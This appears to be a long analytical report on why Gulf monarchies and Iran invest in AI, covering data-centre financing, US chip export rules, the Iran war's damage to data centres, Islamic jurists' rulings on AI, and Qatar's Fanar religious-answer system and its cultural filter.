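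Saudi Arabia also has to turn its fuel into electricity and deliver it to the chips. In November 2026 HUMAIN signed two loans worth up to $667 million with the National Infrastructure Fund, a Saudi state lender. They were the first transactions to follow a January framework of up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million pays for chips that will use about 25 MW. Up to $373 million pays for substations, power lines and grid connections sized for as much as 1 GW, or up to 40 times the power those chips will use.

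Aramco's cash and the two loans add up to $3.3 billion, a small fraction of what the plan would cost. The chip loan works out at nearly $12 million per megawatt, and the Riyadh building contract at $10 million. At those prices together, 3 GW would cost about $65 billion. At the $30 billion per gigawatt of Stargate UAE, it would cost $90 billion.

Even PIF can't easily cover the difference. It has told the companies it owns to draw less on state money, according to Kurt Davis Jr, a financial adviser interviewed by Hancock. HUMAIN therefore plans to sell shares to the public through listings in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund from local and foreign investors for new data centres. Davis calls the timing difficult because HUMAIN would still have most of its construction spending ahead of it at that point.

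Centralised rule makes these decisions quick. In Abu Dhabi, the man who controls the AI company also advises on national security and belongs to the ruling family. In Riyadh, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. Neither man needs an elected parliament to approve a budget or faces voters who object to a power plant.

Concentrated authority also means that few people can stop a bad project. Saudi Arabia has repeatedly cut back its plans for NEOM, the vast Red Sea development that includes Oxagon. A ruler who can commit to 1.5 GW in a single meeting can drop the project just as fast, so foreign tenants have to allow for cancellation.

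### American chips

The Gulf monarchies can't use their money and gas to build AI without chips. American companies design the best AI chips, so officials in Washington decide who in the Gulf may have them.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published its "diffusion framework", which would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries, including the Gulf monarchies, could import. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was scrapping the framework, two days before companies had to comply. Trump landed in Riyadh the same day, and the main Gulf AI deals followed that week.

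Case-by-case bargaining replaced the caps. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. Stargate is a joint venture between OpenAI, the software company Oracle and Japan's SoftBank.

US regulations also still include a worldwide licence requirement for exports of the most advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, enforces it only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in some of them, as it explains in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

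On 10 July 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the UAE from one of its restricted groups to a favoured group with NATO members and other allies. The UAE is the only member of that group outside the multilateral export-control regimes, in which supplier countries agree on what to restrict. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the favoured group, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026).

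The new status is narrower than it sounds. BIS doesn't enforce the chip licence requirement for the other countries in the group, but it still does for the UAE unless the buyer and every end user are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42
- certain American companies and their subsidiaries, among them Amazon, Apple and xAI

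*BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) points out that state-owned corporations don't qualify as government agencies. MGX still needs licences, although BIS has said it intends to review applications involving MGX favourably.

G42 and Core42 will also lose their automatic approval and have to apply for it again unless they become American companies by early April 2027. Hancock reports that G42 executives have held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A national champion may thus have to stop being Emirati to keep its supply of chips, even though Emirati policy is supposed to reduce dependence on foreigners.

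Mohammed Soliman, who wrote a primer on Gulf AI, told Hancock that the Saudi company HUMAIN is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement with Washington. If he is right, the kingdom would have reason to sell part of HUMAIN even if it had plenty of cash.

### The war with Iran

American and Israeli forces began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American troops. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

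In April Iran's armed forces also threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of the supposed site. Two people later confirmed the location to Reuters. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked.

Six people told Reuters that the UAE is revising its plans for the campus. The original design put all 5 GW on ten square miles. Some of the six said the first phase will go ahead there with extra protection, while the rest will probably be spread across several sites around the country. Officials are considering underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The redesign also includes missile interceptors and jamming equipment. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

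Spreading chips across distant sites makes it harder to train a large model, because the chips must exchange data constantly, which is easiest when they are close together. A scattered network is much better suited to answering users' questions. The war may therefore push the UAE further towards running other people's finished models and away from training its own.

The effect on investors is harder to establish. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the region, called the conflict an "economic earthquake" for countries that had long promoted themselves as safe havens. HUMAIN says its timetable has not changed, but it is trying to raise billions and would probably say so either way.

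MGX's $49 billion is weak evidence of confidence in the Gulf, because MGX can spend it in Texas. HUMAIN's October deal with Nvidia for 84 MW of computing is better evidence. According to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), 50 MW is for an American customer, so at least one foreign company was still willing to rely on Saudi computing eight months after the war began. However, the customer is unnamed, and 50 MW is a modest risk for a large technology company. Insurance premiums and loan interest rates for new data centres would show the war's cost more clearly.

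### Income after oil

The shares in AI laboratories fit this motive best. They have already produced a large paper profit, their value doesn't depend on the price of oil, and a missile strike on Abu Dhabi wouldn't destroy them. But their value does depend on investors' enthusiasm for AI, so the Gulf monarchies have replaced some of their old risk with a new one.

Data centres only partly fit the Gulf monarchies' aim of diversifying away from oil and gas. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). To the extent that gas powers the servers, exporting these services is another way of selling gas. It could still be a good way, because foreign buyers may keep buying computing even if they one day want less gas.

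Aramco invests in AI at least as much to improve its oil business as to prepare for what comes after oil. Abdel Azim quotes its chief executive, Amin Nasser, who claims that technology has brought the company $11.3 billion in value since 2023, a significant portion of it from AI. Aramco calculates that figure by its own method, so it deserves some suspicion. But if even a tenth of it is real, it counts against the exception that *Forbidden Fruits* makes for rentier elites, because an oil company that uses AI to drill more cheaply gains directly from new knowledge, and so do the rulers who own it.

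Income therefore explains the shares and much of Aramco's interest. It explains the Abu Dhabi campus less well, because an investor seeking only income would not put $30 billion of equipment next to an air base within range of Iranian missiles.

### American protection

The location makes more sense if the UAE wants the United States to have something to lose there. American-owned servers, like American troops, give the United States a reason to defend the country, but they also give Iran a reason to attack it. Iran struck Amazon data centers there in March.

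The terms of the chip deals support this explanation. A government interested only in returns would have had no need to cut its AI ties with China, and would not want to sell control of its best company to Americans. Besides giving the UAE access to AI chips, the July rule lets its government, including its armed forces, receive certain American military items without individual licences.

It is less clear that AI money bought the UAE its favoured status. BIS lists Emirati investment in the United States, which it values at over $1 trillion, among its reasons, along with trade and the UAE's record against Iran. It also says the UAE "played a key role" in advancing American interests during the 2026 strikes. By that account, the UAE's military help did at least as much to secure chips as its investment did to secure protection. Saudi Arabia has also put billions into American AI but has no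 comparable status.

MGX also invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using USD1, a digital token tied to the dollar. The token's issuer, World Liberty Financial, has links to Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for the commerce secretary to testify about it. The transaction makes it harder to tell what Abu Dhabi got for its money, but it doesn't prove that anyone traded chips for a favour, and the strategic reasons alone could explain the rule.

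The UAE received no guarantee. BIS can change its list by issuing another rule, and the approval of G42 already has an expiry date.

### Standing abroad

Prestige is the hardest motive to test, because almost any large project is compatible with it. A ruler who wanted prestige would announce big numbers early and in front of cameras, as two presidents did when they unveiled a 5 GW site in May 2025. But commercial developers do much the same, because announcing a whole site helps them reserve power and attract tenants.

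The Gulf monarchies' spending is better evidence of their motives than their ceremonies are. Abu Dhabi has finished two buildings, and Riyadh is borrowing to connect data centres that don't exist yet. Prestige probably explains why HUMAIN wants to be known as one of the world's leading exporters of AI when all of Saudi Arabia has less than half a gigawatt of data centres. It doesn't explain the borrowing, because a government that cared only about its image would have little reason to pay for substations, which the public rarely notices.

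Standing can also have practical value. The UAE is now the only Gulf state in its US export group, a status Saudi Arabia also wants. The two may be competing partly to look more modern, but the country Washington prefers also gets its chips sooner.

### Jobs and services at home

Gulf monarchies have long shared oil income with citizens through public jobs, subsidies and cheap services, and citizens have had little say in government. If oil income falls, rulers need another way to pay for these benefits.

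AI could help the monarchies provide public services. According to The Straits Times, Oracle chairman Larry Ellison says Stargate UAE, once complete, will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. The permit services in OpenAI's Abu Dhabi agreements and xAI's promised national layer in Saudi Arabia suggest similar uses. A state can also use the same kinds of systems to monitor its citizens and discourage dissent.

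A data centre needs many workers during construction but few afterwards. Hancock reports that HUMAIN plans a venture fund of at least $10 billion, and that its chief executive, Tareq Amin, says the fund will invest only in companies that either use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or establish a workforce in the kingdom. A start-up can therefore qualify by renting servers, without hiring any Saudis.

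AI might even weaken the old arrangement. Many Gulf citizens have desk jobs with the state, and AI can take over work such as processing permits. A ruler who automates this work saves on salaries, but those salaries help keep families loyal. Saving on salaries is a good reason to buy AI services, but it doesn't explain well why a government would build data centres, since it could rent the same services from servers in Virginia. Keeping citizens' data in the country may be the better reason to build at home.

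### Are the Gulf states only landlords?

Much of the evidence supports the sceptical view that the Gulf supplies land, power and cash while Americans keep everything that matters. An American customer gets 50 of the 84 MW in HUMAIN's October expansion. Nebius, a foreign cloud company, has a preliminary agreement to take up to half of the first phase at Oxagon, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*. American firms on the BIS list can bring chips into the UAE for their own data centres, and the UAE can't make substitutes if Washington stops the supply.

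Defenders of the strategy reply that hosting data centres and owning shares in AI laboratories gives the Gulf states influence, because laboratories short of electricity and capital have reason to keep them content. HUMAIN's condition on its venture investments shows how money can direct business to Saudi data centres. The UAE's investments probably also helped it get better export terms than Israel, a much older American partner.

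A more ambitious version of this reply draws on the history of oil. Aramco began as an American company. It could not remove its wells and pipelines once they were built, and the Saudi government's bargaining position improved year by year. The government bought a quarter of the company in 1973 and owned all of it by 1980. Political economists call this an obsolescing bargain, in which the investor's terms get worse after it has built something immovable.

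Data centres are poor candidates for a repeat of the oil nationalisations. An oil field produces for decades, while AI chips fall behind within a few years and have to be replaced. A Gulf government that seized a data centre would get a building, a power connection and a stock of ageing chips, and would probably never receive another shipment. Ownership is moving the other way, with G42 looking for American investors to hold a majority.

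The influence is limited. It has helped the UAE get chips and better export terms, but there is no sign that it has given any Gulf ruler a say in how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models.

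## How is AI reconciled with Islam in the Gulf?

The Gulf monarchies rely on legal opinions from Sunni scholars and on Arabic models to make AI acceptable at home. Local engineers can control the answers these models give, which they can't do with American models.

### How Sunni jurists judge a new technology

Sunni Islam has no equivalent of the pope. A mufti answers a question with a fatwa, and another mufti may disagree. When scripture doesn't mention something outside worship, such as a telephone or a language model, jurists usually start by presuming that it is permissible. A new ritual, however, needs support from scripture.

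The jurist then considers purpose. A tool generally takes the legal status of whatever people use it for, so a model used to find gas leaks is lawful and one used to sell sexual companionship is not. Finally, the jurist weighs benefit against harm, often by asking how the technology affects religion, life, intellect, family line and property. *Financial applications of artificial intelligence*, a chapter in a Qatari university's research collection, assesses AI in finance against specific legal rules and by its overall benefits and harms.

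This method can lead to opposite answers. Jurists may forbid a lawful act because it tends to lead to an unlawful one, and Saudi clerics used that argument for decades against women driving. Jurists could forbid almost any general-purpose technology on the same grounds. The ruling depends heavily on how much harm the jurist expects, so whoever picks the jurist can influence the ruling.

### May Muslims use AI at all?

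The broadest collective answer comes from the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from the 57 states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (fiqh is Islamic jurisprudence). It met in Doha in May 2025. According to the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

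- its creation, use, funding and outcomes have a lawful purpose
- it brings benefit and prevents harm
- it does not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols
- it protects information, rights and freedoms
- it does not threaten individuals, society or national security
- its use is honest, documented and transparent

The academy named no product or company and created no body to check compliance. But HUMAIN's investment in xAI would be hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the funding condition, because xAI offers chatbot companions. The national security condition is easier for governments to accept because they decide what counts as a threat.

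The documents the jurists reviewed included the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, launched it in September 2024 with ICESCO, an Islamic counterpart to UNESCO. ICESCO's 53 member countries approved it in March 2025, according to the abstract of the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026).

Most of the principles in ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) would suit a secular charter. They include human dignity, fairness, human control of AI and compensation for harm. In a summary for education ministers, ICESCO lists the charter's models, which include guidelines from UNESCO, the European Commission and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. ICESCO criticises existing charters for presenting their principles as universal while ignoring local culture. The most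 distinctive contributions of its own charter are a principle of "truth and authenticity" and an emphasis on the central role of the family.

ICESCO also describes AI as a continuation of Islam's scientific tradition and warns that the Islamic world may receive only 2% of AI's global benefits by 2030. It seems at least as worried that Muslim countries will have too little AI as that AI will conflict with Islam.

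### May a machine issue a fatwa?

The presumption of permissibility doesn't settle this question. A mufti makes a claim about God's law, for which jurists require qualifications including religious learning, sound character and an understanding of the questioner's circumstances. A machine can imitate the learning, but it is hard to see what good character or understanding a person's circumstances would mean for it.

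The academy's resolution does not address the question. It recommends studying whether AI should have legal personality, which is a separate matter, since companies have legal personality but are not asked for fatwas. Mohammed Al-Issa, head of the Saudi-backed Muslim World League in Mecca, holds that AI has no awareness or independent judgement and that humans should keep final authority over critical decisions, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam.

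Official bodies differ on which religious uses of AI they accept. Turkey's Diyanet and Egypt's Dar al-Ifta are wary of AI in religious matters, whereas Saudi Arabia's Manara robot already answers worshippers from a stored database. Qatar's state-sponsored model, Fanar, goes further by writing new answers to religious questions. It also has a component that explains what verses of the Quran mean, a use of AI that Egypt's scholars ban.

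### Who appoints the scholars?

Almost all these authorities depend on governments. The Saudi king appoints the Senior Council of Ulema, Egypt's president appoints the grand mufti who leads Dar al-Ifta, and the UAE's cabinet created that country's fatwa council. The UAE government has also set out AI policy directly in *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to make the country a global hub for AI and to ensure that people use it ethically.

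The Doha resolution was not very independent either. Qatar's prime minister was the session's patron, and the country's minister of Islamic affairs gave the welcome speech (International Islamic Fiqh Academy, 2025). ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, chaired the committee that drafted the session's decisions (ICESCO, 2025). ICESCO was one of the charter's two sponsors, so its head oversaw the wording of a resolution that cites the charter. The other sponsor, SDAIA, had already developed Saudi Arabia's ALLaM models when it helped write the charter's AI ethics for the Islamic world.

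None of this proves that the jurists were insincere, since an independent scholar using the same presumption could easily have reached the same answer. Still, the official bodies are permissive about AI in general, which their governments want, and stricter about its use for fatwas and the Quran, where it could replace the clerics themselves.

### Fitting Arabic models to local norms

*Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arabic makes up about 0.5% of web text, compared with about 46% for English. A model that learns from the web therefore learns mostly from people outside the Arab world. Developers can correct for this at several stages.

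Gulf states can start reconciling AI with Islam through the training data. SDAIA's researchers trained ALLaM on a mixture of Arabic and English and expanded its vocabulary to handle Arabic better (Bari, Alnumay and colleagues, *ALLaM*, 2024). They also used translated text to carry knowledge from one language to the other. They then tuned the models on human preferences, which gives the people who rate the answers some influence over how the models respond. The ALLaM models range from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, according to *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* (2025).

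Qatar built its 27-billion-parameter Fanar model on Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download and modify. The Qatari team trained it further on about 120 billion tokens, or word fragments, of selected text, using 256 Nvidia chips. The team describes the platform as having "no dependency on external AI providers". This is true in that Google can't switch Fanar off, but Qatar did not choose the text Gemma was first trained on.

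The UAE has two families of models: Falcon, developed by the government-backed Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Jais, developed by G42 and its partners. The first Falcon models were trained mostly on English web pages, while Jais was bilingual from the start. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) lists Jais and ALLaM among the models whose developers aim for cultural fit as well as good Arabic.

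Developers can also add a filter to a finished model, and Qatar's is the best documented. Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025), in *FanarGuard*, began with complaints from Fanar's users about answers that clashed with Arab norms. They expanded these into a list of topics, including apostasy, secularism, male guardianship, homosexuality and the role of religious leaders. Language models then wrote questions on each topic and answered them under two sets of instructions, one to respect Arab and Middle Eastern traditions and the other to reflect Western liberal values.

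Other language models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmlessness and for cultural fit. Promoting a view that conflicts with core religious or cultural values earns a 1. The researchers averaged the judges' scores for harmlessness but took the lowest for cultural fit, so a single disapproving judge could set the score. They trained FanarGuard to predict these scores from 468,000 prompt-answer pairs. Whoever runs the filter chooses the score below which it blocks an answer.

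On a separate test, the filter's scores differed from human ratings by an average of 0.79 points on a five-point scale, and the human raters differed from one another by 0.80. The filter is about as good as a person at this task, but people disagree substantially. Fatehkia and colleagues deliberately ignore differences between Arab communities and look for widely shared norms. A Qatari woman who wants the best case against guardianship laws may therefore get a worse answer than one who wants the case for them.

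### One question through Fanar

*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes the part of the Fanar platform that handles religious questions. A user in Doha might ask, for example, whether Islam permits music, which scholars have disagreed about for centuries.

A small classifier first detects whether the question is about Islam, with 94% accuracy. A language model then assigns the question to one of nine types, such as a request for a legal ruling, a verse or a calculation, with about 90% accuracy. The question about music counts as a request for a ruling.

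The system next searches a library that includes the Quran, hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did), classical law books and modern fatwas, and by default retrieves up to twelve documents. Fanar's language model uses them to write an answer. Its standing instructions rank the Quran first, then authenticated hadith, scholarly consensus and analogy. They also require it to separate the ruling from the evidence, cite its sources and express uncertainty when those sources conflict. Another program looks for quotations from the Quran and replaces them with the verified text. FanarGuard checks the result before the user sees it.

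Scholars influence the model's answer only through the library of documents it searches, so whoever selects those documents has a great deal of power. If the library held only fatwas against music, the model would find no disagreement to report.

Engineers also make choices about Islamic law. Zakat, the annual alms tax, is due only from people whose wealth exceeds a minimum, which jurists set at the value of either 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver. Fanar's calculator uses whichever is worth less, because some scholars hold that this benefits the poor. That is usually silver, so a person with modest savings may owe 2.5% by Fanar's calculation but nothing according to a mufti who uses gold.

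Inheritance law leaves less room for choice. If a man leaves a wife, a son and a daughter, the wife gets one eighth and the son gets twice the daughter's share of the rest, so he gets 14/24 and she gets 7/24. Where Sunni schools of law disagree, the calculator shows both results. It does not cover Shia law, although many Gulf citizens are Shia. Its answers matched 91% of the time in one check against 883 published fatwas, and 84.5% of the time in a second check with a different setup.

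Abbas and colleagues write that Fanar does not issue binding fatwas, but fatwas, unlike a judge's verdict, are never binding. Of 705 real questions from users, 31% asked for a legal ruling, and Fanar's answers to such questions include a section headed "Ruling". Qatar seems to have accepted machine-written fatwas in practice without any authority saying so.

### How accurate are the answers?

Abbas and colleagues compared their system with other models on five tests. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

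| Test | Fanar with religious tools | Fanar alone | ALLaM 7B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic culture (PalmX) | 85.5 | 72.5 | 45.5 | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| Inheritance (QIAS) | 72.2 | 63.5 | 52.4 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| Ethical principles (IslamTrust) | 94.2 | 83.2 | 57.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Open questions on Islam (IslamicFaithQA) | 65.4 | 48.2 | 42.7 | 51.2 | 56.6 |
| Fatwa-style questions (FatwaQA) | 65.1 | 44.5 | 31.5 | 63.6 | 67.0 |
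| Average | 76.5 | 62.4 | 45.9 | 77.1 | 79.6 |

The religious tools raise the system's scores by 17 points on open questions about Islam and by 21 on fatwa-style questions. Even so, more than a third of its answers on those two tests were not correct, which is a high error rate for advice on religious law.

The American models had no access to a religious library or the web, which gave Fanar an advantage, but they still did slightly better on average. Fanar beat Gemini 3 Pro only on PalmX and IslamicFaithQA, two tests that some of Fanar's developers had helped to write. This overlap may only reflect a small research field, but tests by outsiders would be more convincing. The comparison also puts Saudi Arabia at a disadvantage, since it includes ALLaM's smallest model and not the 34-billion-parameter version behind the HUMAIN Chat app.

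Users seem fairly satisfied. They liked 77% of the answers they rated, though they rated only 6,441 of about 1.9 million uses. A user who needs to ask about inheritance would also find it hard to notice a wrong answer.

A national model makes more sense as a way to control the answers than as a way to make them accurate. A Gulf government that mainly wanted accuracy could connect an American model to the same library and would probably get better results.

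### Did approval come before the investment?

The states invested in AI before the Riyadh Charter and the jurists' meeting in Doha. Abu Dhabi released Falcon and Jais in 2023. SDAIA's researchers published their ALLaM paper in July 2024, two months before the charter. *Fanar* (2025) appeared in January, four months before the Doha meeting. It describes an early version of a platform sponsored by Qatar's communications ministry, and that version already had a system for religious questions.

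ICESCO started earlier than these dates suggest, as its executive council ordered work on the charter in December 2022. The biggest Gulf AI deals came about a week after the Doha resolution, but a 5 GW campus takes longer than that to plan. In December 2025, ICESCO and SDAIA were still signing an agreement to put the charter into practice, according to ICESCO (2025). Religious approval may have made the investment easier to defend, but there is no sign that any ruler waited for it.

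### Adaptation or filtering?

The Gulf monarchies needed very little doctrinal adaptation, which *Forbidden Fruits* calls repair, because AI conflicted with little in their existing doctrine. The jurists in Doha applied the presumption of permissibility, which is centuries older than AI, without reinterpreting any belief. The exception is the mufti's role, where Qatar's practice has moved ahead of official doctrine.

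All three states rely mainly on filtering, though the evidence is uneven. The design of Fanar shows this clearly for Qatar. Saudi Arabia combines filtering with clerical supervision, as in the Manara robot. Abbas and colleagues also cite a system from HUMAIN's researchers that detects and corrects false quotations from the Quran and hadith. The evidence is weaker for the UAE, whose developers have released Falcon and Jais as open-weight models. Anyone can download and retrain these models, so a determined user can remove any restrictions they contain.

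Filters on national models also do not cover foreign ones, such as Grok in Saudi Arabia and OpenAI's models in Abu Dhabi. For those, Gulf governments depend on what American companies agree to filter.

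## Why does Iran pursue AI under sanctions and war?

Iran's leaders have kept announcing AI plans since 2021, despite US sanctions and the war that began in February 2026. The sanctions forbid American companies to do business with Iran's government or sell it advanced chips, so it can't rely on those companies to filter their chatbots, as Gulf governments do. *Forbidden Fruits* implies that sanctions should make blocking AI more attractive.

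### From a speech to a law

In November 2021 Ali Khamenei, then Supreme Leader, said that AI would help determine how the world is run, and told Iranians to aim for a place among the top ten countries in AI. *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), a study by the American security company Recorded Future, traces the national programme to this directive. Officials compared the AI strategies of 23 countries and wrote a roadmap for reaching the goal by 2032. The roadmap called for $8 billion of investment, 600,000 trained experts and an AI sector worth 12% of GDP.

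The National AI Document followed in June 2024. It came from the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which answers only to the Supreme Leader. Iran's new rulers created the council after the 1979 revolution to bring universities into line with the revolution's ideals. The document aimed to put Iran in the world's top ten within ten years, according to EghtesadOnline's *Iran approves general articles of AI Document* (2024), so the deadline had slipped from 2032 to 2034. Recorded Future reports that the approval involved a review of 18,000 supporting documents to make sure the project was not "tainted by Western influence". The programme's planners had, however, just studied 23 foreign strategies.

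Iran's official AI document, the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution's *سند ملی هوش مصنوعی جمهوری اسلامی ایران* (2024), opens by listing the bodies it is for. They include the ministries of science and industry, the armed forces' General Staff, the Intelligence Ministry and the management centre of the seminaries that train Shia clerics.

Iranian planners combined technology targets with religious language long before they turned to AI. Iran Data Portal's *The 20-Year National Vision of the Islamic Republic of Iran* envisioned a country that would rely on "the eternal Divine power" and by 2025 rank first in its region in knowledge and technology, "with an Islamic and revolutionary identity". The AI goal continues that plan, with a new deadline and a global rather than regional scope.

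Al-Alam, an Iranian state channel, reported in *إيران تقر قانونا وطنيا لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) that the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Qalibaf, sent President Masoud Pezeshkian a 12-article national AI law in September 2026. The Guardian Council, whose clerics check every law against Islamic law, had already approved it. Iran's AI programme therefore has formal religious clearance, which no Gulf ruler waited for before investing in AI.

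In a message to the police on 8 October, the new Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei's son Mojtaba, asked for better police technology, including "the purposeful use" of AI in data analysis. That could mean anything from planning patrols to tracking protesters. Foreign newspapers emphasized the remark, as in The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026), but AI appears in only one clause of the full text, published in Al-Manar's *رسالة السيد القائد مجتبى خامنئي بمناسبة أسبوع قوى الأمن الداخلي* (2026).

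Khamenei wants AI for police work, which he describes elsewhere in the message as a religious duty. He calls security one of God's most important blessings and police service a form of jihad, and praises officers who kept working from streets and cars after American and Israeli strikes on their stations.

Pezeshkian has a more practical interest in AI, which he wants to use to raise productivity and improve product quality. At a national AI exhibition in Tehran on 2 December, he said that the country's affairs must not remain "in words and theory" and that officials should get to know the latest advances, according to HispanTV's *Irán apuesta por aplicar la IA para impulsar la productividad* (2026). His complaint seems fair after five years of documents.

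### Who is in charge?

Part of the delay comes from rivalry between institutions. Iran Daily reports that the communications ministry and the national cyberspace centre drafted one AI document and the Supreme Council another. *Control Over Innovation*, by Filter.Watch, a group that monitors internet censorship in Iran, describes four layers of state directives that often compete.

The National AI Organisation has had a confusing start. President Ebrahim Raisi ordered a national AI centre in December 2023 and died in a helicopter crash the following May. The organisation opened in Tehran in July 2024. A month later, Ali Khamenei told Pezeshkian's new government that Raisi's "good initiative" was still unfinished. In December 2024 the cabinet was drafting its charter, and in March 2025 the semi-official news agency Tasnim suggested that the government might dissolve the organisation.

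Parliament then voted in late October 2025 to create the organisation again (Sultanli, 2025, *Iran Establishes National Artificial Intelligence Center*). The bill gave the organisation three months from the law's enactment to write a statute with eight other government bodies (IMNA, *Iran Establishes Independent National Artificial Intelligence Organization Under Presidential Supervision*). If the final law kept that deadline, the statute is due around mid-December 2026, almost two and a half years after the organisation opened.

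The law puts the organisation under the president, which might settle who runs it. Who pays for it is still unsettled, because it must rely on existing staff, facilities and funds. The Supreme Council still answers to the Supreme Leader, so a president who disagrees with the council about AI would probably lose.

### Independence as a duty

Ali Khamenei argued for AI mainly on grounds of independence. In August 2024 he told officials to "master" the technology's deeper layers and warned that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, might one day oversee AI. Iran has been in dispute with that agency for more than twenty years. Khamenei seems to have concluded that countries with their own AI will write the rules and latecomers will have to ask permission.

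The argument for building AI in Iran is roughly that whoever controls AI will have power over everyone who depends on it. The leading AI companies are based in the United States, which has sanctioned Iran for decades and has now bombed it. On this view, Iranians have a duty to build their own AI because a country that rents it from an enemy can lose access overnight.

The Islamic Republic's constitution makes self-sufficiency in science and technology a goal of the state. Shia jurists also teach a rule, based on a verse of the Quran (4:141), against letting unbelievers gain power over Muslims. Iranian clerics have long used this rule to oppose foreign control of the economy. Recorded Future connects Iran's AI programme to the "resistance economy", the policy of making at home what sanctions keep out.

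Iran's Supreme Leader, himself a jurist, declared AI necessary and others worked out the details, whereas in the Gulf governments wanted AI and jurists confirmed that it was permissible. In *Review of the Islamic Republic of Iran's strategies for developing artificial intelligence*, for example, Feizafra (2025) bases a strategy for AI infrastructure on the Supreme Leader's statements. Iran did not have to reinterpret doctrine to justify AI, because independence was already a revolutionary aim and AI was another way to pursue it.

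Mojtaba Khamenei has continued the theme, telling winners of science and sports medals in late October 2026 that Iran's strength relies on scientific authority, according to Press TV's *Leader outlines roadmap for an ‘ever-stronger Iran’* (2026). The usual Persian phrase for scientific authority, *marja'iyat-e elmi*, uses the word for the authority of the highest-ranking Shia clerics.

Almost no result could count against the self-reliance argument, which is one of its weaknesses. Its supporters can credit self-reliance if Iran's AI improves, or blame sanctions if it doesn't and call for more self-reliance. The argument also covers only who owns the technology, and a model built in Iran can still give answers that the country's clerics consider heretical.

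### Clerics and machines in Qom

Clerics in Qom, the centre of clerical training in Iran, have more to lose from a religious chatbot than most Sunni muftis do. A practising Shia who isn't a scholar normally chooses a living senior jurist, called a marja, follows his rulings and pays religious taxes to his office. That money helps fund the seminaries. A believer who starts asking a chatbot for guidance may stop following the jurist and later stop paying taxes to his office.

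A machine can't formally take the marja's place. The traditional conditions require a marja to be a living man of sound mind, a Shia of just character, and able to derive rulings from the sources himself. Software might one day meet the last condition but not the others.

Supporters of AI in Qom therefore present it as a research assistant. Mohammad Ghotbi, who heads a technology centre there, told the Financial Times in 2023 that AI could help a senior cleric issue a fatwa in five hours instead of 50 days, but could not replace him. The figures are a promoter's estimate, but the use is plausible because much of a jurist's work is finding and comparing texts, and Qatar's Fanar already does the searching. Fanar also writes the answer, the step that Qom reserves for the cleric.

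AI could also weaken the case for clerical rule in Iran, a problem the Gulf's hereditary monarchs don't face. Iran's constitution gives the highest office to a jurist, on the theory that the person who governs should know God's law. If software could answer questions about the texts better than any cleric, a cleric's learning would be a weaker reason to obey him. Defenders of the system can reply that the constitution also requires the Leader to have justice, piety and political judgement. That answer works as doctrine, but it rests his claim less on scholarship, which other clerics can examine, and more on character, which they mostly have to take on trust.

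Iran's courts may have to face this issue before its seminaries do. The judiciary has an AI system called Tenad, trained on 110 million rulings, and Filter.Watch warns that it could build old biases into the legal system and remove human oversight. Classical Shia law requires a judge to have much the same learning and character as a jurist who issues fatwas. A system that only finds similar cases would be as harmless as Ghotbi's assistant, but one that decides cases would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

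### What Iran has to work with

Recorded Future found several conflicting figures for Iran's AI budget. The Supreme Council's approval came with 3.5 trillion tomans, which one report converts to more than $83 million, while another puts the initial budget at $50 million. Iran has several exchange rates, which probably explains some of the gap. A third figure is about $100 million for the year to March 2025. Recorded Future puts comparable budgets at about $1.2 billion for the UAE and $2 billion for Saudi Arabia.

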